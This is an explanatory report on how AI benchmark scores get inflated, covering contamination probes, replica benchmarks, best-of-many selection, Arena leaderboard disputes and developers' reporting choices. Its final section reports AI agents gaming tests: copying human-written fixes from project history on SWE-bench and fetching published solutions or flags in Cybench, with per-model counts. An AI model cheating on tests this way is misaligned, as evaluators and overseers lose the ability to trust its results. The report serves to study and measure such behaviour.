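A researcher without access to the training data can test the model's memory instead. One method hides an answer option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces one exactly has probably seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports this test for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new questions' hidden options correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a few successes don't prove that a model has seen the questions before.

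Reciting whole items is stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes giving several test items to base models, which have only been pretrained, and letting them continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the official solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9%. The 96% is hard to explain without exposure, but a model that fails to recite an item may still have learned from it.

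The best-known memory probe is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI first became suspicious of its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks require a new setting called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django having added a setting of that name in about version 4.1.

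OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the issue, the human-written fix and the tests, and could use 15 turns per item to try different ways of eliciting what the model had memorised. After each turn, another model judged how much new, specific information it had revealed. A further check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had itself revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or the wording of the task for some items, in places word for word.

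This shows that all three models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI published examples of strong recall but no count for each model, and a model may recite a fix that it could also have worked out. Fifteen turns of probing may also bring out memories that don't affect an ordinary attempt. If GPT-5.2 owed all 31 of its surprising successes to memory, they would account for 31/500, or 6.2 percentage points, of its score. The true effect may be smaller, because a model can sometimes guess a name that the issue leaves out, or larger, because memory could also have helped on ordinary tasks.

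*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates that allowing for contamination lowers the resolution rates of the ten best submissions by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. These are relative reductions, so an 11.8% reduction would take a score of 80% to about 71%. On Multi-SWE-bench the average reduction was about 20% for easy bugs and 40% for medium ones, as one would expect if memory helps most with bugs a model can't fix by itself. Any such estimate depends on separating the loss of remembered material from other changes in difficulty.

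### Bugs that were never in the benchmark

OpenAI's probe had no comparison group. A model that knows Django's code well might recall any of the project's bug fixes, whether or not SWE-bench includes them. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in October by pairing 199 SWE-bench Verified tasks with bug fixes from outside the benchmark. The two fixes in each pair came from the same project, were made within a year of each other, and were similar in size.

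The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the project's name and the text of an issue, but not the code, and asked them to name up to three files that the human repair had changed. In about half the pairs, at least one issue named the right file, so the team dropped those pairs. A further check removed one more pair, which left 100.

| Model | Right file, benchmark issues | Right file, matched issues | Difference (95% interval) |
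|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10 points (−3 to +23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7 points (−7 to +21) |

Both models did better on the benchmark's issues, but both intervals include zero. With this much variation, detecting a true 10-point difference 80% of the time would take about 350 pairs. Even a clear difference could have arisen because OpenAI's reviewers had picked the Verified issues for their clarity. The comparison could also miss exposure that the two groups share, because the matched fixes are public too and both models may have trained on them.

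In a second test, the models had to reproduce lines from the repair. Human reviewers found five answers that contained code specific to the human repair, but the automatic scorer had detected only one of them, so Yang and colleagues drew no conclusion about how often models reproduce repairs.

They also audited nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, for three kinds of exposure. A model can see the answers in training, an agent can look them up during the test, or the harness can reveal them by mistake. The team could not rule out any of the three for any setup. It confirmed leaks in four setups, all through the harness. A study of training data would not have found these leaks.

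### Comparing dates

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training data ended. Researchers can therefore compare its scores on questions from before and after that date, or compare models whose training data ended at different times. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses the second method to check a set of questions about annual reports. The set's author had kept the questions and answers private until late 2025.

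A sudden fall in scores at the cut-off date suggests prior exposure, but newer items may be harder, or about subjects that the training data covers less well. Comparing older models with newer ones is also risky, since newer models usually differ in much more than their exposure to one test. Cut-off dates are often unpublished. Yang and colleagues found one for GPT-4.1 but none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

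### Writing the test again

A replica of the original test, made with new items, avoids the problem of dates. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet, following the original instructions and using the same photo-sharing site and period. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. Researchers had been tuning programs to both original test sets for almost a decade.

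Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the 2012 network that made ImageNet famous came 64th on both versions. On ImageNet the new scores followed a simple line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 70% on the original would score 57.5% on the replica, and one that scored 80% would score 68.6%, so a 10-point lead became an 11-point lead. The latest models tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. If the gains of the previous decade had come from tuning to the old photographs, the latest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

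A flaw in how the dataset was replicated probably explains most of the fall. The team had matched photographs by the share of paid annotators who agreed with the label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this method is biased, because a share based on a few annotators is partly luck and some difficult photographs therefore qualify as easy ones. After they measured agreement again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

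The best-known replica for language models is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. It has 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models. The team took more care to match the original's difficulty than the ImageNet replica's creators had. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

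Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Scores fell for almost every size of Phi and Mistral model, but hardly at all for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models. With 1,205 problems, a score of 80% has a margin of about ±2.3 points, so a small drop for one model could easily be chance, but a drop across a whole family is harder to attribute to chance. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops. This relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation in the drops, so memorised problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

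The models whose scores fell could still do mathematics. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall. Mistral is unlikely to have removed the test questions from the training data of only one model, so more capable models probably rely less on memorised answers. GSM1k can't show whether this also holds for harder tests, on which today's leading models still fail some items.

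### Contaminating a model on purpose

All these methods look for exposure after it has happened, but researchers can also expose a model to the questions deliberately and measure the effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to scores, but about 100 copies raised them almost to the maximum.

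The gains came entirely from recitation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was practically zero. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the choice of words more random, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on few copies. The drop was larger because one wrong token can derail a recited solution.

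This design gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but only for models like those in the experiment. The largest had 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than any leading model. One hundred copies of the test made up about 2% of that model's training text, but would make up only about 0.0005% of a corpus of 30 trillion tokens. Larger models also benefited more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 doesn't apply to leading models.

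Spiesberger and colleagues got a different result with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by rewritten items from one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on that half, and 10 to 11 points higher on the half left out of training.

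The researchers call this dose realistic, but they took the rate from MBPP, and Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the lead also arose because the clean model got worse during training. Still, two other models showed the same pattern, and a replica of the benchmark would not detect it. If practice on some items raises scores on all items of that kind, a model will also do well on newly written ones.

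Whether that counts as inflation depends on how much the improvement carries over to other tests. Olmo 3's scores on a different set of detective stories hardly changed, but they were close to chance anyway. When the researchers fine-tuned on duplicates of MBPP, scores on HumanEval rose from 55% to 67%, which looks more like an improvement in programming.

### Practising the format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, study score gains that do not depend on leaked questions. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a test demands to choose training data, for instance by including many multiple-choice questions. They consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

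The researchers divided 56 base models into those from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe such practices. With equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8k. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, around 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8k. This improved the older models a great deal but the newer ones only a little, leaving no significant difference between the two groups.

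Memorised answers could have produced the original gap, so the team changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These tests usually check which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Older and newer models did equally well in that format, but the newer models scored higher when the team listed the same answers as options A to D. The questions were the same, so the newer models had mainly learned how to take a multiple-choice test.

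Developers can target a benchmark quite precisely without copying its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and pretraining on the closest matches. Even these were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for shared text would probably not flag them.

The effect also appears in models trained to reason. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other groups had fine-tuned. The fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on the test questions, giving it one solved example but no other answers, and rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer. This nearly closed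 the gap. One exception, a version trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead, so some fine-tuning does add ability.

### Whether rankings survive unequal exposure

Hardt argues that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them. The ImageNet replica supports this, and so does an experiment called ImageNot. Researchers built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and found that they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

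The argument works if exposure helps all the models about equally. Suppose one model would score 70% without exposure and another 74%. If exposure adds 8 points to both, the scores are too high but the models stay in the right order. If it adds 8 points only to the weaker model, that model leads by 78% to 74%. The designs in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same training images, so their preparation was equal. Today's developers each choose their own data, and Hardt himself warns that this threatens the rankings.

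The evidence suggests that prior exposure often differs enough between models to matter. On GSM8k, some model families had an advantage of several points and others had none, and ERNIE reproduced ten times as much of HumanEval as DeepSeek did. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained their 56 models on the same practice material, the models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8k ranking, and one moved 21.

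Exposure can also change the ranking at the top of SWE-bench Verified. Seven of the ten best submissions in *BenchChecker* use models from the Claude 4 family, yet their estimated score reductions range from 8% to 11%, or 6.2 to 8.6 points on a score of 78%. That 2.4-point difference is three times the typical gain from one record to the next in 2025, but it is too small to overturn a 15-point lead.

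Giving models equal practice for each benchmark can make their rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, two benchmarks ranked an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order (a Kendall's τ of 0.52). Afterwards, the average was 88% (0.76). Differences in the models' strengths probably do not explain all of the earlier disagreement, because even the two mathematics benchmarks disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs before fine-tuning and on only 8% afterwards.

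The remedy requires the ability to fine-tune every model, which outsiders often lack for the leading commercial ones, and these 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters. A model that has memorised answers also keeps its advantage, because training the others on the format doesn't teach them those answers. The adjusted ranking shows which model has the most potential after further training, which is useful to a firm that plans to train a model on its own code. A firm that will use the model as delivered may be better off with one already trained on similar work.

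## Developers' choices that raise reported scores

A developer can raise a reported score without training its model on anything like the test. It can try many versions and publish the best result, tune a version to the style scorers prefer, or compare its result with results that rivals got under worse conditions. Every number may be true, and each practice has legitimate uses, so these choices are harder to judge than leaked answers.

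### Publishing the best of ten

Suppose the company with the 80% score tested ten equally able versions of its model and announced only the best result. The winner's curse inflates the top score on any leaderboard, even when nobody intends it, but here the developer chooses which score to report, and readers never see the nine lower ones.

A single score has about a 7% chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of ten independent scores is that lucky is

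1 − 0.933¹⁰ = 0.50.

The best of the ten is therefore about as likely as not to be 1.5 standard errors too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average is 1.54 standard errors, and with a standard error of 1.8 points the overstatement is 1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 points. It grows slowly as the developer tries more versions:

| Versions tried | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 1.8 |
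|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |

These figures assume independent errors, but ten versions tested on the same 500 issues would share some of their error. If the only independent part were the variation between runs, which Bjarnason and colleagues measured at 1.1 points for one model, the best of ten scores would be about 1.7 points too high. Errors are much closer to independent on a site where every version gets its own prompts and voters.

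### Rankings made from votes

The best-known site of that kind is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its current name in January 2026. The company reports more than 5 million monthly users. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

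The site turns visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 10 points above should win 51.4%. The formula can also compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply that A would usually beat C.

That inference works only if a chain of votes connects all the models, the prompts stay similar over time, and nobody has selected the ratings for being high. The site also filters the votes before calculating ratings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), removing repeats of very common prompts discards about 10% of votes, and another filter removes conversations where the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name. Since September 2025, the site has also dropped votes from people who seem to vote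 arbitrarily.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the site's own policies had biased its ratings. They analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected random matches from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

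On Chatbot Arena, a developer could test several private variants of a model, see how they all scored, and then release only one. "The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, 16 more from Meta on the vision leaderboard, and none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because the variants were identified by asking them who made them, and a model can name the wrong maker. Meta's total was probably unusual because the company was about to launch Llama 4.

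The team simulated the effect by drawing variants' ratings from a bell curve and recording the highest. A summary in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the detailed account reports about 50 points from 20. By the arithmetic above, the first result would require the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Because the simulated gain depends almost entirely on this assumed spread, it shows the direction of the effect but not its size on the real site.

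The live experiments are better evidence. In March 2025 the team entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The team also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of these scores had margins of error of around 20 points, so the 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, and a developer who published only the higher score would have benefited from chance. The 38-point gap is just over two standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

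Private variants also give a developer more data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of matches, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company.

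To measure how much such data helps, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the site. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of training data from the site | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
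|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, did not improve. Of the prompts on the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with one month's prompts has some idea of what voters will ask the next month.

The last complaint is about retired models. The site listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matches. The mix of prompts changes over time, so a model that leaves early keeps a rating based on the old mix. The share of prompts in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

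Several members of the team work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary ones. They disclose this, and the live experiments don't depend on anyone's good faith, but the conflict of interest is a reason to read the operators' answer closely.

### The operators' reply

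LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure, arguing that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports an effect of that size. With 3,000 votes between well-matched models, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6.3 rating points. The best of 50 equal variants would then score 2.25 × 6.3 = 14 points too high.

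The site also correctly points out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, but this doesn't answer the criticism that a developer can choose between two noisy scores. Its argument about ArenaHard is stronger. A language model does the judging on ArenaHard, so a doubled win rate there doesn't mean a doubled win rate among human voters.

The dispute was partly about what counts as an open model. LMArena says open models accounted for 40.9% of its matches and accuses the paper of reporting 8.8%. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its share for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena responds to the charge of favouritism by saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models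 in 2025. This policy still helps large companies most, since they have more variants to submit.

The deeper disagreement is about what selection does. LMArena argues that helping developers to find their best model is a good thing. If variants really differ, the winner owes its lead partly to ability and partly to luck:

share of the lead due to luck = error variance / (error variance + variance of true ratings).

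Suppose that ten variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the standard error of each measured rating is also 10. The best measured rating will be about 1.54 × √(10² + 10²) = 22 points above the variants' average, and half of that will be luck. The lucky 11 points will disappear as new votes come in, but the other 11 will remain because they reflect a real preference among the site's voters. A rival that tested only one version would not get the temporary gain or the lasting one.

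### The rules in late 2026

The site has changed several rules since the dispute. In July 2025 it began giving more weight to less frequent matchups, and in September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models it had tested privately before release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy, keeps that label until a model has collected enough votes after release. It also provides for a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

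Arena still allows developers to test many variants in private, withdraw them, and receive the results and conversation data without publishing any of it. Singh and colleagues asked for every score to be permanent and public and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

The label corrects for luck only gradually if pre-release votes stay in the calculation. The policy requires at least 1,000 votes for a stable rating, which gives a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would start about 17 points too high. After 4,000 new votes, the old ones would make up a fifth of the total and the excess would be about 3 points. Dropping the old votes would remove the excess immediately.

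In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to companies, including the model labs it ranks. This commercial interest makes public rules and public data more important, though it doesn't show that any ranking is biased.

### Llama 4 and the voters' taste

Meta combined selection and tuning when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised the Maverick model's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score was just below that of Google's best model, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Although the announcement mentioned the experimental version, a reader could easily have taken 1417 for the score of the downloadable Maverick. Testers soon noticed that the two versions differed.

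Three days after the launch, the site published more than 2,000 of the model's matches. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The site then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, behind models that were many months older, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews reported that Meta said it often explores multiple variants and that the customised one was optimised for chat.

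Voters reward more than correct answers. Arena had a language model label the tone of replies and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. To separate style from substance, the site adds a term to the rating formula:

log-odds that A beats B = rating of A − rating of B + b × (difference in style),

where b is the advantage that voters give to a style. The first version covered length and formatting, and a later one added emoji and tone. With the later version, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank while Claude 3.7, which writes more plainly, rose. The correction is imperfect because good answers may also tend to be longer or friendlier, in which case it removes some real quality too. Other rankings have adopted similar corrections. The one in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also allows for loading time.

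Length and formatting explain only some of Maverick's original position. According to The Decoder, it fell from second to fifth with the first correction switched on, but that is still far above 32nd. The two versions must also have differed in tone or in other ways that voters noticed.

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had all the scores in the launch table, and users couldn't have downloaded one model with both Maverick's chat style and its programming ability.

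### Four launches in one week

In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within a few days, and all four reported results on DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes this benchmark as 113 original programming tasks from 91 open-source projects. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, collected the scores:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|---|
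| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Meta's lead over OpenAI is 1.3 points, or between one and two of the 113 tasks. Even under identical conditions, a single run scoring 75% has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so the top three would be indistinguishable. The conditions differed, and the developers only partly disclosed them.

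Marie also found that the comparison tables combined scores from different sources. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard. OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 contains the same four rival scores as Anthropic's table, in the same order. Marie says that copying a published score is often reasonable, and it can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But a developer might give its own model the newest harness, the highest settings and weeks of tuning, then compare it with older results for its rivals' models.

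Two of the tables disagree sharply about the same models on AutomationBench:

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Claude Opus 5 leads in both columns, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. Taking the Claude score from Anthropic and the GPT score from Meta would instead put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by almost 20 points. Marie attributes gaps of this size to some mixture of benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets and scoring. The announcements don't give enough detail to identify which of these are responsible.

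Reiter (2025) recounts that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that Reiter thinks was perhaps justifiable, but that made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### Effort, attempts and the choice of benchmark

The harness can affect a score as much as a new model can. It determines the prompt, the tools, what happens when the model's working memory fills up, and whether a crashed attempt is retried. Marie cites SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

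Most leading models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. A table that compares one model at maximum effort with another at medium partly compares their reasoning budgets. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of DeepSWE tasks at a median cost of $5.80 per attempt and GPT-5.4 solved 56% at $3.30, but across all the systems tested, higher spending didn't consistently bring better results, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026).

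Giving a model several attempts at each task raises its score if one success counts as a pass. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a task, its chance of passing at least once in four tries is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%. The gain is smaller when a model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. In a test by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once (95%). A launch chart might accurately show either figure. For DeepSWE, Epoch AI plots the share of single attempts that pass and keeps the best-of-four figure separate.

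A developer can also choose which results to publish. Senior SWE-Bench, a test of more open-ended programming, reports two scores. The "basic" score counts working solutions, and the "tasteful" score also takes their design into account. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives both:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
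| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

OpenAI could truthfully claim first place on one score and Anthropic on the other. Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models take 20 independent tests, each will come out ahead on about ten, and either developer could publish a table of only the tests its model won. A given model also has a 40% chance of at least one lead that looks statistically significant, because 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40.

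### The case for tuning

Developers have a good argument for tuning the harness, since nobody uses a programming agent without one. If a better way to search files lets the same model fix more bugs, customers benefit from the improvement. A company that sells a model with its own harness should therefore be able to report how well the two work together.

Identical conditions can also favour one model by accident. DeepSWE's standard harness makes every model edit files through a command line. Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark, acknowledges that GPT and Claude models may have trained with their own editing tools, as ProPakistani reports. The harness does not provide those tools, so it may understate both families' abilities, and not necessarily by the same amount. A common harness measures how well each model performs with that harness, which is a fair test for a firm that plans to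 build its own harness.

The argument is weaker when customers don't get the tuned system. A score obtained with an unreleased harness, or with an effort setting too expensive for ordinary use, shows what a model can do but not what a buyer will get. The argument is weaker still when a developer tunes on the benchmark's own tasks, because the developer may keep changes that help only with those tasks. Comparing a tuned model with rivals on default settings can't show which is better, even if the tuning produced a real improvement. A fair comparison would give each model the same tuning budget and use tasks outside the benchmark for the tuning.

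Testers can report a model's score both with its developer's own agent and in a common harness. Arena's programming leaderboard has listed GPT-5.5 at a named effort setting with the label "codex-harness", which means the score is for the model combined with OpenAI's own agent. Comparing that score with one from a common harness shows how much of the performance depends on the agent.

### What a developer would have to disclose

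Most of the missing information would fit in a paragraph under the results table:

| What to disclose | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of variants and runs, and how the developer chose among them | Estimate how much of the score is luck |
| Exact model version, and whether customers can use it | Rule out a case like Llama 4 |
| Harness, prompts, tools, effort setting, and limits on time and tokens | Repeat the test, or see that two scores aren't comparable |
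| Cost per task | Compare models at the same budget |
| Attempts per task, and whether one success is enough | Separate reliability from best-case performance |
| Benchmark version and any tasks left out | Check that both models took the same test |
| Source and date of every rival's score | Spot old or borrowed results |
| All the benchmarks the developer ran | See the losses as well as the wins |

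Readers can correct a score for the choice in the first row if the developer discloses it. If the company disclosed that its 80% score was the best of ten equally good versions, with independent errors of 1.8 points, a reader could subtract 2.8 points and get 77.2%. That is below the rival's 79.2%, which needs no such correction if the rival made only one attempt.

Naming the benchmarks before testing would prevent a developer from dropping the unfavourable ones later. Publishing the record of each attempt would go further by letting outsiders check the settings and see how the model passed each task.

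## Models that cheat during a test

The record of an attempt can show that a model passed an item without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that can reach a later version of the project can copy the human-written fix from it and pass the tests. NIST gives an example from its own evaluations. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, flagged 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro, a competitor to DeepSWE, because the agent had taken the answer from the project's stored history.

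Test cheating is gaming by the model itself, and researchers often call it reward hacking. It can happen whenever the test scores only the outcome and the model can still reach that outcome by forbidden means. An agent that can run programs and search the web has many more ways to do this than a model that can only write text. Training may encourage cheating, because developers reward models for successful outcomes, and a shortcut that passes can earn the same reward as honest work.

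### 210 passes, 132 of them legitimate

Cybench is a benchmark of puzzles from past hacking contests. The player has to exploit a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden string, called a flag, and contestants have published many of the solutions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 23 of the medium-difficulty puzzles to 22 models from seven developers. The team works for Dreadnode, a security company, and ran the tests with the company's commercial software. Dreadnode may benefit from the message that AI agents need closer checking, but the team published its counts for every model and puzzle, so readers can check the arithmetic.

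Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 records. A language model read every record for signs of cheating, a program searched for suspicious commands and search terms, and a person settled the disagreements that remained. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating, and the results were:

attempts = 22 × 23 = 506

pass rate = 210 / 506 = 41.5%

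share of passes that involved cheating = 78 / 210 = 37.1%

legitimate solve rate = (210 − 78) / 506 = 132 / 506 = 26.1%.

The overstatement varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 puzzles, but only 8 of Claude's passes were legitimate, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.4 passed 10 puzzles, only two of them legitimately. Models cheated in 167 of the 506 attempts, and 89 of those 167 still failed.

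"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour, because the baseline instructions let models use web search freely. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 began by analysing the program, recognised a puzzle from a 2023 contest, downloaded the official solutions and found the flag there. A person given the same instructions might have done the same. The team also counted a search for a published solution as cheating even if it found nothing, so the search may not have helped in some of the 78 passes.

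### Telling models not to cheat

The second set of instructions told models to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag directly. The third listed the forbidden actions and warned that taking any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Instructions | Attempts with cheating | Pass rate | Passes that involved cheating | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
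| No rule | 33.0% | 41.5% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Plain rule | 18.6% | 42.2% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Detailed rule and warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

(The middle row leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its attempts without doing anything.)

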